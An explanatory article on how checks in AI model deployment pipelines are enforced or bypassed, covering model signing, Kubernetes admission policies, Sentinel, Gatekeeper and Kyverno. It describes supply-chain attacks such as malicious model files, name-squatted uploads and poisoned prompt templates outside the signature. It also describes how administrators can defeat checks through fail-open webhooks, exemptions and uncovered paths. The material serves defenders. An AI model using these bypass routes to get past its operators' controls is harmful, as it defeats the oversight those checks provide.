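# Advisory and mandatory enforcement of checks in AI deployment pipelines

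## What is checked before a model runs, and who can skip the check

A trained AI model is a set of files. The largest hold the weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and smaller ones hold settings, a vocabulary and sometimes program code. To offer the model to users, a company copies these files to machines it owns or rents and runs software there that answers requests. Engineers call this deployment, and they call the steps from the published files to the running service a deployment pipeline. Software along the pipeline may check where the files came from, whether their licence permits the intended use, and who may send the model requests.

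A check is advisory if the party being checked can ignore, override or disable it, and mandatory if that party cannot avoid or alter it. The same rule can therefore be mandatory for a junior engineer and advisory for the machines' administrator, who may be able to edit it in two minutes.

### From the model hub to the user

The pipeline for an openly published model usually begins at a model hub, a public site where developers upload models for others to download. Hugging Face runs the main one. A cautious company does not let its production machines download files directly from the hub. Someone first copies the chosen model into an internal registry, a private store of models the company has looked over, and this step is an obvious place for a check. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" here, software that inspects the file format,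 verifies any signed statements about the model's origin, scans for embedded code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's worked example, a model arrives with no identified signer and in a format that lets code run on loading, so the gate quarantines it with a note of what is missing. The paper includes a plan for evaluating the gate but reports no results yet.

The model then has to get from the registry to a machine. Large services often run on a cluster, a group of machines under common control software, usually Kubernetes. An engineer submits a description of the service, the cluster accepts or refuses it (a step called admission control), and the control software then assigns the work to one machine, called a node. The weights normally travel separately from the description. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes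 how this works in KServe, a widely used open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes. A helper program starts on the node, downloads the model from the address in the description, and exits before the model server starts. The cluster therefore accepts the request before any of the model arrives.

Next, a serving engine such as vLLM loads the weights into the memory of the accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. Loading is itself a risk because some file formats allow code inside a model file to run at this point. A gateway in front of the engine receives users' requests over the network, identifies the senders and forwards the requests it accepts.

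No single supplier makes all this. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, give the example of an operator who keeps model files in Amazon's S3 storage and serves them through vLLM behind a gateway called Envoy. They also measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects and found that it pulls in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. That stack includes software for collecting data and training models, so one serving machine runs much less code, though still a lot.

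### Provenance, licence and access

A provenance check examines who produced a model's files, from what, and by which process. It relies on cryptographic hashes and signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice even a one-bit change to the file gives a different hash. A signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given piece of data, and that anyone with the matching public key can verify. In model signing, the publisher signs the hashes of all the model's files, and the recipient recomputes the hashes and verifies the signature. This gives strong evidence that the files are the ones the publisher signed, but weaker evidence of how they were produced. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can repeat a training run and get the same weights bit for bit, so a matching hash cannot confirm that the training happened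 as recorded.

Licence checks compare the terms attached to a model with how the company plans to use it. Software can read a label such as "non-commercial", but it cannot determine from the downloaded files whether the company's planned use is commercial.

An access policy lists who may deploy the model and who may send it requests. The rules for requests have to apply to every call, whereas the provenance and licence checks usually happen once, at or before start-up.

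The enforcement point for any of these rules is the component that carries out the decision to allow or refuse. It may be a line in a download script, a policy in the cluster, or code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to reach files, memory and devices. Its location matters because anyone with root privileges, the rights of the administrator's account, can change nearly any file and stop nearly any program on an ordinary machine.

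### Two meanings of "advisory"

People call a check advisory for two different reasons and often run them together.

First, the check may only warn. Kliukovkin has proposed signature checks for KServe with two settings. In "enforce" mode, a model with a bad or missing signature does not start. In "warn" mode, it starts anyway, and the failure appears as a status message, an event and a number on a monitoring chart. He intends the warning mode as a temporary state for companies with many unsigned models in service, and says bluntly that it is not a security control.

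The second reason is that the checked party controls the check. Even a check that blocks reliably is advisory to someone who can remove it. For example, when a developer's request breaks a Kubernetes admission policy, the developer gets an error, and the service is not deployed. But the policies are themselves objects in the cluster, and anyone with the right permissions can delete them, as Kubernetes (2026) acknowledged when it released version 1.36. An administrator can delete a policy, deploy what it forbade, and then restore the policy, so it binds only the developer.

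Version 1.36 partly addresses this problem. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, the cluster's control server can now load policies from files on its own disk when it starts, and those policies can protect the ordinary ones from modification. The feature is in alpha and off by default. Someone with root access to the machine that holds the files can presumably still edit them and restart the server, but fewer people have that access.

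Turning a warning into a block prevents the deploying engineer from ignoring the check, but not from suppressing it. Conversely, if a check only raises an alarm, but the alarm goes to a log that a separate security team keeps and the engineer cannot alter, the engineer can ignore the alarm but not suppress it.

Whoever controls a check also controls the evidence it leaves behind. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes an operator, the party that administers the machines, who has told a regulator that the live service runs one particular audited model. A reviewer later inspects the signed logs, but every field in them came from the software whose integrity is in question. If someone had swapped the model, the logs could still be well formed and every signature valid. The paper proposes attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of which software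 a machine has loaded.

### What it takes for a check to be mandatory

The standard account of a check that nobody can skip is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share, and it asked a panel to work out what that would take. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that the commercial systems of the day were unfit for it, because their designers had pictured a benign environment. The existing controls were there to contain accidents and errors. The panel's alternative was the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what the user behind it may do. It had to meet three conditions:

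- It is tamper-proof. If the parties it constrains can alter it, its decisions are worthless.
- It runs on every access. Any program that may bypass it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it meets the other two.

Anderson's own example of a system that fails these conditions is a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own stretch of memory. But the program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write data, and most of the supervisor ran with that memory check suspended, so the check did not run on every access. The supervisor itself was too large to qualify as the monitor, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000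 instructions, far too many to test exhaustively. Teams hired to break into it had succeeded several times.

Few checks in a model pipeline come close to this standard. Each can be judged by the size of its trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes hardware and firmware as well as software. Kliukovkin lists what his proposed signature check has to trust: the description of the service, the cluster's policies and control software, the node, the program that runs containers (the packages in which the software ships), and every container that shares the model's storage. He notes that anyone who can rewrite the description can defeat any check on the files.

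Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) make a similar concession about the other end of the pipeline in *Language Model Security Modules*. They built a mediation layer into vLLM, modelled on the Linux kernel's security hooks, that holds back a model's answer until checks on the model's internal activity have run. They caution that a serving engine has neither a kernel's isolation nor its resistance to tampering, so they assume that the operator is honest and that nobody has compromised the engine. They do not claim to prevent the operator from choosing or changing the policy, which users cannot do.

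Discretionary and mandatory access control are older terms that only partly overlap with advisory and mandatory enforcement. Under discretionary access control, as NIST's *discretionary access control (DAC)* defines it, a person who has access to something may pass that access on or change the rules for it, as with ordinary file permissions. Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets the rules and the owner of the data cannot change them. NIST's *mandatory access control (MAC)* gives a military example in which the individual who owns a document cannot decide who holds a top-secret clearance or relabel the document from top secret to secret. But under the same definition, an organisation can name "trusted subjects" who are exempt from some or all of the constraints. A machine can therefore run mandatory access control as defined while every rule remains advisory for the administrator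 who writes the policy.

### Four parties a check may have to stop

The mildest case is a careless employee who copies a model from the wrong address or forgets to read the licence. This person will not try to bypass a block, so one that is on by default is enough, and a clear warning is often enough too.

An outsider who supplies a malicious model never logs in to the company's machines. They control the model files, and perhaps whatever is stored beside them, including the signature, and they rely on someone inside the company to load the files. Cesarano and Monperrus cite researchers who disclosed in February 2024 that about a hundred models on Hugging Face carried code that would run on any machine that loaded them. To stop such an attack, a check has to run before the model is loaded, because after that the outsider's code is already running inside the company with whatever rights the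 loading program had.

An administrator with root access can change checks in scripts, serving engines and cluster settings, because these are all files or processes. The administrator may be malicious or under pressure to get a service running quickly, or an attacker may have stolen their password. To constrain anyone with root access, a check has to be enforced somewhere root cannot reach, or at least leave evidence that root cannot forge.

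The owner with physical possession of the hardware can also open the case, attach probes or replace parts. Anderson's principles do not cover this owner, because they assume adequate physical security and working hardware. Processors now offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that software relying on such an area is probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. The administrator and the owner may be the same firm, but in a rented data centre they are usually different firms, and each may want protection from the other.

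*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) instead sorts adversaries by their role in the supply chain, as developer, deployer, end user or fine-tuner, and rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but they are ready only against a cooperative deployer and a user of low to medium capability. No mechanism rates as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are one person's judgement (a second rater re-scored seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five), but the method is sound because Ansari treats each rating as a claim about a mechanism against a named adversary. The four parties have access to different parts of the system, and that access determines whether a check binds them.

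### A running example

A hypothetical company wants to run an openly published model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB, so a check that reads all of them takes noticeable time. The company has three rules. The model may start only if it carries a signature from an approved publisher. Its licence must permit commercial use. Only the customer-support team may send it requests.

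The company copies the model from a public hub to its internal registry. The service runs on a Kubernetes cluster in a rented data centre. A helper program downloads the weights to a node, vLLM loads them, and a gateway takes the support team's requests.

Any of the four parties could cause these rules to be broken. An employee finds a variant of the model that scores better on support questions and starts deploying it, without noticing that its licence forbids commercial use. An outsider uploads an altered copy under a name that differs from the real one by one letter. An administrator with root wants to put a new version into service before the publisher has signed it, and also wants to try the model despite not being on the support team. The firm that owns the data centre controls physical access to the machines, which hold 140 GB of weights and the support team's conversations in memory.

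## Warn, block or override: how enforcement settings work

In the running example, an employee is about to deploy a model whose licence forbids commercial use. Suppose the company has a rule against this and its software detects the breach. Depending on one setting, the service starts but shows the employee a warning, does not start, or waits until someone with the right permission approves it.

A policy engine reads the written description of a proposed change, tests it against the company's rules and returns a pass or a fail. Companies use general-purpose engines for model services because those services run on the same machines and clusters as their other software. The engine normally checks only the description of a change, so a model with the wrong licence label can pass.

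### Sentinel's three levels

HashiCorp runs HCP Terraform, a hosted service that creates machines, networks and clusters from written descriptions. Its policy framework, Sentinel, keeps each rule separate from the consequence of breaking it. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* defines three consequences:

- Advisory: the change goes ahead, and a warning appears on screen or in a log. This is the default.
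- Soft mandatory: the change stops unless someone overrides the failure.
- Hard mandatory: the change stops, and the only way past the policy is to remove it.

Whoever deploys a policy picks its level, so the same rule can warn in a test environment and block in production.

The soft level separates the person who wants a change from the people who can approve it despite a failed check. It also leaves a record that somebody knowingly overrode the check. On HCP Terraform, users with the "manage policy overrides" permission can do this by clicking a button on the run's page. The override applies only to that run, and the same check applies again on the next one. But if administrators give the permission to every team member, the employee with the wrong licence can approve their own deployment, and the soft level then provides only a record of the override.

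Users can sometimes override a hard mandatory policy, despite the level's definition. HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* describes an option that lets an administrator make a whole set of policies overridable, whatever the level of each policy in it. HCP Terraform can also run Sentinel rules in a mode called policy evaluations. In that mode, according to HashiCorp's *View policy enforcement results*, the service converts both the soft and the hard level into a single "mandatory" level that users with the permission can override. In *Hard-mandatory policies can be overridden*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, a user named Florian reports that while preparing a customer demo he found he could override a policy he had set to hard mandatory, and wondered whether that was expected. He seems to have run into one of these two settings, either of which would explain what he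 saw.

In HCP Terraform, the meaning of "mandatory" depends on the type of rule. The service also accepts rules written for Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, and rules in HashiCorp's own Terraform policy framework. Mandatory OPA rules can be overridden, but mandatory Terraform rules cannot. Terraform rules can also run at apply time, after the service has finished making the changes, which is too late to prevent them.

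### The cluster's versions: Pod Security, Gatekeeper and Kyverno

Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods and groups the pods into namespaces, named partitions of the cluster that often belong to one team each. Its built-in Pod Security check compares each pod's security settings with one of three profiles, from unrestricted to strict. Pod Security doesn't check models or licences, but its enforcement settings are the simplest of the three tools. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission*, written for version 1.35, lists an "enforce" mode that rejects the pod, a "warn" mode that sends the user a message, and an "audit" mode that adds a note to the cluster's audit log. A namespace can use all three modes at once, for instance enforcing the middle profile while warning about breaches of the strict one.

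Users cannot override the rejection of a single pod, but the modes are labels on the namespace, so anyone allowed to edit those labels can switch from enforce to warn. Instead of creating pods themselves, engineers usually submit a Deployment, a template from which a controller (a program inside the cluster) creates the pods. Warn and audit apply to the template, but enforce applies only to the pods. The cluster therefore accepts a Deployment that breaks the rule but rejects every pod made from it, so an engineer who overlooks the warning is left with a service that never starts.

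Gatekeeper, which builds on OPA, and Kyverno are add-ons that let a company apply its own rules, such as a list of approved software sources. Gatekeeper's *Handling Constraint Violations* describes three actions. "Deny", the default, rejects the request. "Dryrun" lets the request through and lists the violation in the rule's status, and "warn" does the same but also tells the submitter immediately. An administrator must turn on logging to record all these failures in a log. The action can also differ by location. In Gatekeeper's example, a new rule denies in tests before deployment but only warns at the cluster, so that a faulty rule does not block live services.

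Kyverno's current settings are Deny, Warn and Audit. Kubernetes uses the same names for its own built-in rule type, which Kyverno's *Validating Policy* extends. Many existing installations still use an older type with two settings, Enforce and Audit. Kyverno (2026) deprecated that type in August with version 1.19, and Kyverno's *Overview* estimates that it will be removed in November. Kyverno's *Policy Reports*, written for the much older version 1.9, describes reports that show only the current state of the cluster, with no history and no entries for requests that the engine blocked. These omissions make it harder to work out how well a rule performs.

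| Engine | Settings | Who can let one failure through | What it records | Who can change the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel on HCP Terraform | Advisory, soft mandatory, hard mandatory | Holders of the override permission; for hard mandatory, only if the set or the mode allows it | Result of each run, and that someone overrode it | Whoever manages the policy set or the repository that holds it |
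| Pod Security | Warn, audit, enforce | Nobody, though administrators can define exemptions in advance | Message to the user, note in the audit log, counts of evaluations and exemptions | Whoever can edit the namespace's labels |
| Gatekeeper | Dryrun, warn, deny | Nobody, though administrators can define exemptions in advance | Violations in the rule's status; a log of failures if switched on | Whoever can edit the rule |
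| Kyverno | Audit, Warn, Deny | Whoever can create an exception | Reports that mark exceptions as "skip" or, optionally, "pass" | Whoever can edit the policy |

The signature check that Kliukovkin proposed for KServe has the same kind of switch, and so do access controls in the Linux kernel.

### How a blocking rule becomes optional

A rule set to deny has no effect while the engine that enforces it is down. Gatekeeper works as an admission webhook, which means the cluster's control server sends it each request over the network and waits for an answer. If no answer comes, the control server can either let the request proceed (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* calls this a direct trade-off between availability and enforcement. Gatekeeper fails open by default because its developers cannot know how reliable a given cluster is. A background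 audit should later find offending services admitted during an outage, but they will already be running. The audit cannot find forbidden deletions, because the deleted objects are no longer there to inspect. It presumably also misses short jobs that finish between audits.

Failing closed can deadlock a cluster, because Gatekeeper usually runs on the cluster it guards. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* describes what happens if someone deletes every node. Gatekeeper stops because it has no machine to run on, and nobody can add a node because that request needs a response from Gatekeeper. An administrator can break the deadlock by deleting the webhook's configuration. This should always work, since Kubernetes does not send changes to webhook configurations through admission webhooks. The same permission also lets an administrator disable the checks when there is no emergency. *Fail Open Mitigation*,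 from the policy software vendor Styra, recommended that webhooks covering all resources fail open, with monitoring to find what got through unchecked.

Broken rules raise the same choice as broken servers. HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies* explains that if a Sentinel policy contains a syntax error or cannot find a library, the run stops and nobody can override it, even at the soft level. Kubernetes' built-in rule type leaves the choice to the administrator. *ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding*, from the documentation of the Kubernetes distribution OKD, describes a failure setting that also covers rules that do not compile. Unless that setting is "Fail", the cluster ignores such errors, so a rule with a typing mistake may check nothing.

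Exempt namespaces are a more deliberate gap in enforcement. Companies usually exempt the cluster's own system services first, because these have to start even when the policy engine has not. To exempt a namespace in Gatekeeper, an administrator has to list it in the start-up settings and then put an "ignore" label on it. Gatekeeper's *Exempting Namespaces* explains that both steps are required because, with the label alone, anyone allowed to modify a namespace could exempt everything in it. A separate webhook checks the label and, unlike the main one, fails closed by default. It runs only when someone changes a namespace, so an outage of this webhook does less harm.

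Exemptions are easier to grant than to withdraw. In Google's Policy Controller, which uses the same label, taking a namespace off the exempt list does not remove the label, according to Google Cloud's *Exclude namespaces from Policy Controller*. The namespace presumably stays outside enforcement until someone notices, although the audit still covers it. A Pod Security exemption, by contrast, skips the warnings and audit notes as well as the block, and is recorded only in a counter. Pod Security can also exempt users, but if an administrator exempts the account of the controller that creates pods from templates, every user who can submit a template is exempt as well.

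Kyverno stores exceptions as separate objects, so a team can get past a rule in individual cases without anyone editing it. Kyverno's *Policy Exceptions* gives the example of an exception to a rule against containers that run as root. It admits pods whose names begin with "legacy-app" if they carry a security ticket number and a note declaring strict network isolation. These conditions are weaker than they look, because the sample accepts any ticket number that is not blank and reads the isolation claim from the description that the requester wrote. Somebody still has to look up the ticket and test the isolation. A pod that fails the conditions also gets in if it matches a second exception that has none. An administrator can have the report mark exempt services as "pass" instead of "skip", in which case any simple count includes them among the compliant ones.

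None of the sample exceptions has an end date, so each would last until someone deleted it. This makes it important to control who can create one. Kyverno's *Policy Exceptions* (for the older version 1.11) suggests doing so through access rights, a dedicated namespace or the company's review process, and notes that Kyverno's own rules can limit what an exception may contain. Old services can also be exempt without a written exception. Under Kyverno's older rule type, a service that already broke a rule when the rule was introduced can keep receiving updates that break it, unless an administrator turns this off. Kyverno's *Validate Rules* presents this as a way to avoid disrupting existing resources. At the hypothetical company, it could allow unsigned models already in service to stay there.

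Finally, a workload may start somewhere the engine doesn't check. HCP Terraform checks only the runs that go through it, and an administrator can exclude whole projects from a policy set. An engineer with the password to the company's cloud account could manually rent a machine and run vLLM on it. Someone who can log in to a cluster node could start vLLM there without sending the cluster a request. A rule can also cover less than its name implies. The documentation of Big Bang, a US Defense Department platform, shows how to limit a rule to a list of namespaces and warns of the risk from resources outside that list.

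### Counting what gets through

A small formula shows how much each of these gaps matters. The number of violations that reach production is

N · v · (1 − c · d · b)

where N is the number of deployments and v the share that break a rule. The other three terms describe the check: c is the share of deployment paths it covers, d the share of violations it detects on those paths, and b the share of detected violations that somebody or something then stops. For a warning, b is the share of people who heed it.

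In this invented example, a company makes 1,000 deployments a year, and 5% of them, or 50, break a rule. The check covers 80% of paths and detects 90% of the violations on those paths.

| Setting | c | d | b | Violations that reach production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, heeded 40% of the time | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 35.6 |
| Block, with some overrides | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 15.8 |
| Block, all paths covered | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 7.25 |

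Switching from a warning to a block removes more than half of the leakage, but tightening the setting further achieves little. If the company abolished overrides and raised b to 1, 14 violations would still get through, whereas covering the remaining paths would reduce the number to 7.25. An administrator who has already switched to blocking should probably look for forgotten namespaces before debating who holds the override permission.

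The least certain input is b. The 40% is a guess, as the product manuals explain how to find violations but don't report how often engineers ignore a warning or override a block. A company could measure its own rate by following each warned deployment for a week or so and recording whether the engineer fixed it, withdrew it or left it running. It would have to store the warnings itself if its engine's reports keep no history. Overrides are easier to count because each one is a separate action by someone with permission to override.

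The formula also depends on the unstated assumption that a violating deployment's chance of taking a covered path equals the share of all paths that the check covers. This is reasonable for mistakes, since the employee who overlooked the licence has no reason to avoid the check. Even then it can be somewhat inaccurate, because people make more mistakes under pressure, which is also when they may use the uncovered emergency route.

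It fails when someone breaks the rule on purpose. Suppose that 5 of the 50 violations are deliberate and that the people responsible know an uncovered path. For them c is zero, so all 5 get through, however good the detection is. The 45 mistakes leak at the old rate, which adds 14.2 and brings the total to 19.2 instead of 15.8. Deliberate violations make up a tenth of the attempts but about a quarter of the violations that reach production. Raising coverage from 80% to 99% would stop about seven more of the mistakes but none of the deliberate violations, as long as those people could reach the uncovered 1%.

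Outages work the same way. If Gatekeeper fails open and is down 1% of the time, at random, effective coverage falls from 0.8 to 0.792 and expected leakage rises slightly, from 15.8 to 16.1 violations a year. But an insider who can see that the service is down can wait for an outage to get a violation through.

Different adversaries control different terms. An outsider who uploads a malicious model can shape its files to escape detection but cannot choose the company's deployment path, so coverage still helps against them. An administrator can choose an uncovered path, and can also set b to zero by changing the setting from deny to warn.

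### The case for warnings, and against defaults that an operator can revert

Despite these drawbacks, warnings are useful for trying out new rules, which are themselves untested software. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends switching from deny to warn or dryrun when testing new rules or upgrading a platform, since a badly configured rule can disrupt services that have nothing wrong with them. The trial period also gives the company its first real estimate of v, at least on the paths the check covers.

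False alarms are the bigger problem over time. Suppose the invented company's check wrongly flags 2% of the compliant deployments it covers. It covers 760 of the 950 compliant deployments, so it flags about 15 of them, along with 36 real violations. If the rule blocks, nearly three in ten of the people it stops have done nothing wrong, and they will ask for exceptions or for the override permission. A block that produces many false alarms can therefore end up with a low b and a long list of standing exceptions. This is arguably worse than a warning, because managers believe that the rule is in force.

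If a customer-support model fails at night and the only working replacement is an older, unsigned version, a rule with no override keeps the service down until someone removes the rule, and that person may forget to restore it. An override that covers a single run and leaves a record seems safer. This is a decent argument for the soft mandatory level, which allows overrides, provided that the engineer who wants the deployment cannot also approve the override.

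Metere (2026) takes the opposite view in *enclawed*, which presents a hardened version of OpenClaw for organisations such as banks and hospitals. OpenClaw is an open-source gateway that connects a personal AI assistant to chat services and model providers, most of which such organisations could not permit. Metere argues that turning off the forbidden parts in the settings would not be enough, because the software ships with 78 modules that these organisations would have to forbid, and any upgrade, new employee or plugin installation might switch one back on. He wants these modules removed from the source code, so that the unsafe state is "unreachable rather than merely unselected". On this view, a rule in a configuration file does not enforce anything if the operator can revert it.

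This argument is convincing for accidents, since nobody can enable a missing module by mistake. It is weaker against a determined operator, who can install the original software instead of the hardened version. Metere's own design, enclawed, also has a reversible switch. It comes in an "open" flavour that mostly warns and an "enclaved" flavour that blocks, and a single environment variable, a setting passed to a program when it starts, selects between them. The program reads the variable once and keeps that choice until it stops running, so a plugin can't change the mode partway through. But an operator who controls how the program starts can presumably change the variable and restart it.

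Metere is also assessing his own system, enclawed. He reports that it passes 356 tests, 95 of them simulated attacks. He also compared it with eleven other products and found that only enclawed has all nine of the properties he chose. The tests are some evidence that the code does what he intended, but they are not an independent attempt to break it. He says the work is not a certification.

His argument and the case for warnings conflict less than they seem to, because the company and the employee are different parties. The company in the example can keep a warning mode for new rules and an override for emergencies and still bind the employee, as long as the employee needs someone else's approval to use either. It could keep the policies in a repository where a second team must approve every change, so that switching from deny to warn takes two people. An administrator with root access to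 the cluster's control machines could still bypass the repository and change the live settings directly.

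## What signatures and provenance records prove about a model

The hypothetical company's first rule is that a model may start only if it carries a signature from an approved publisher. Even if no engineer can deploy a model without passing this check, the protection it gives depends on what a valid signature shows about the files.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format in which one signature can cover the weights, settings, vocabulary and even the datasets. It works in four steps:

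1. The publisher's signing tool computes a hash of each file.
2. The tool writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. The recipient's tool recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, verifies the signature and checks that the signer is one the recipient accepts.

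For the third step, a publisher can use a long-lived secret key, but somebody must guard the key and replace it if it leaks. Google (2025) notes that the average developer would not want to do this. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools and services, is an alternative. The developer logs in through an identity provider, such as an employer's login service, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that identity. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. If a thief signs something with a stolen login, the login's owner can discover it only afterwards, by checking the log.

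The fourth step needs a policy that names the permitted signer. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes a claimed identity and the provider that vouches for it. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models use one IBM email address and IBM's own login service. Without a named signer, the check would not stop the outsider who uploads an altered model under a name that is one letter off, because the outsider can sign it with their own identity and the signature will be valid. The company rejects that signature only because the signer isn't on its list, and an administrator who can edit the list can add their own name.

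Users who follow the instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate from the same catalogue service. Someone who took over that service could presumably replace all three with a matching set. A company can guard against this by obtaining the certificate once through a separate channel and keeping its own copy.

A valid signature from the right party shows that this party signed exactly these bytes. It does not show that the model is safe, since a publisher can sign a model that contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. It also does not show that the model is current, because an old release with a known fault keeps its valid signature. If an approved publisher has signed fifty models, the company cannot tell from the signature alone whether it has the one it meant to run.

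### Prompt templates and settings outside the signature

A chat model needs more than its weights to answer a question. A template puts the user's words into the format the model requires, a settings file controls how each word of the answer is selected, and other code may clean up the answer. If the signature covers only the weights, anyone who can edit these files can change what users see without causing verification to fail.

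Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested this on fifteen models by changing only the wrapper (the template and the code around the model) and its settings file, which together altered answers after the model had produced them. The alterations were harmless stand-ins, such as an added banner or disclaimer. On the five models in the main test, the altered behaviour appeared at rates of 91% to 100% without any defence, and 75% to 82% with signatures that covered the weights or software packages but not the wrapper and settings. The signatures probably did not cause that drop, since they did not cover the altered files. The paper attributes such variation to how each test displayed, parsed and filtered the outputs.

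Ordinary quality tests would probably have missed the change, because the altered wrapper moved the score by less than two percentage points on six of the seven benchmarks that Arif and colleagues ran.

OMS allows signing the whole bundle, which blocks this attack. But someone still has to choose which files to include, and the verifying tool can skip files too. IBM's command ignores two version-control items, which looks harmless, but a careless engineer could use the same option to skip a template. The publisher's manifest also can't cover the instructions and code that the customer-support team writes after the download, so the company has to sign those itself.

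Verification is also difficult because companies combine parts from several sources, such as a model and an adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model for a particular task). *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that current systems cannot verify a combination of models, adapters and prompt templates as a whole while still verifying each part efficiently. Valid signatures on the model, adapter and template don't show that anyone approved running them together.

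### Why nobody can recompute the weights and compare

A signature over every file still covers only the finished product. With ordinary software, an outsider can check the build by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites tests in which more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, were identical when rebuilt.

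Repeating a training run generally does not produce identical weights, partly because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first gives 1. A GPU runs thousands of calculations at once and does not always combine the results in the same order. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that these differences compound over millions of training steps, even when both runs use the same machines.

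Suppose an attacker takes over a publisher's training machines and plants a backdoor in a model. The publisher then signs the model and a record of its training in good faith. A customer who could afford to repeat the training would get different weights, but this would not reveal the backdoor, because weights also differ between honest runs. Frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto, which attach signed statements to the steps of a build, do not solve this problem. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that they only shift trust to whoever issues the statements. Google claims that users can trust a signed model, on the stated assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

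Something similar has already happened to ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in early 2026 attackers got into the automated build system of LiteLLM, an open-source library for calling AI models, and published a release that stole passwords and keys. They point out that a compromised build system can attach valid signatures to malicious output, because the output comes from the legitimate system.

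One proposal is to reduce how much has to be taken on trust. An outsider could in principle repeat the data preparation, file conversion and quantisation (storing the model's weights at lower precision), then compare the hashes of the results. Only the training itself would then have to be taken on trust or supported by evidence from the hardware. Provenance records for datasets would help at the start of this process. C2PA is a coalition that sets standards for labelling the origin of digital content. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes storing a dataset's hash in a signed record so that users can detect later changes. Users can then confirm that the dataset is intact, but not that the publisher trained on it.

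### Quantised copies and the signed original

Quantisation is repeatable only if the person who did it has disclosed enough detail. This matters because quantisation is so common. The company's model takes up 140 GB, but a version with four to five bits per weight needs only about 40 GB and runs on cheaper hardware. Often someone other than the original publisher makes this version. According to Hugging Face (2026), individuals and small groups who quantise and redistribute models now influence a meaningful portion of what typical users can run.

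The publisher's signature covers the original files. Quantising the model changes their hashes, so that signature can't verify the quantised copy. The person who made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai point out that this proves only that the copy came from that person. A dishonest quantiser can validly sign a tampered copy, and nothing in the signature links the copy to the original. To establish that link, someone has to quantise the original again and compare the results.

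Liu and Tsai measured how often an outsider would have the information to do this. They studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. In August 2026 they listed the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They took one representative file from each and checked for four things:

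- the full-precision weights that went into the quantiser
- the version of the quantising software
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one, which records the weights that matter most when the model processes sample text
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings that produced the quantising software

None of the 198 files had all four. Of these, 148 lacked only the software version and build environment, and the other 50 also lacked the weights or the calibration file. But GGUF has no field for the build environment, so every file was bound to fail that part of the test. Liu and Tsai acknowledge this, and they also searched the publishers' model cards. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, but none named the compiler or the processor type. The result therefore reflects what publishers disclose and what the file format records, and does not show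 that the files are impossible to rebuild.

Liu and Tsai chose four repositories from a publisher who discloses more than most, and tried to reproduce a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. The table shows how many tensors (the arrays that hold a model's weights) matched exactly on x86, the processor type in most servers.

| Model | 4-bit file, card only | 4-bit file, with missing details | 8-bit file, card only | 8-bit file, with missing details |
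|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 | 393 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 at best | 339 of 339 | 339 of 339 |

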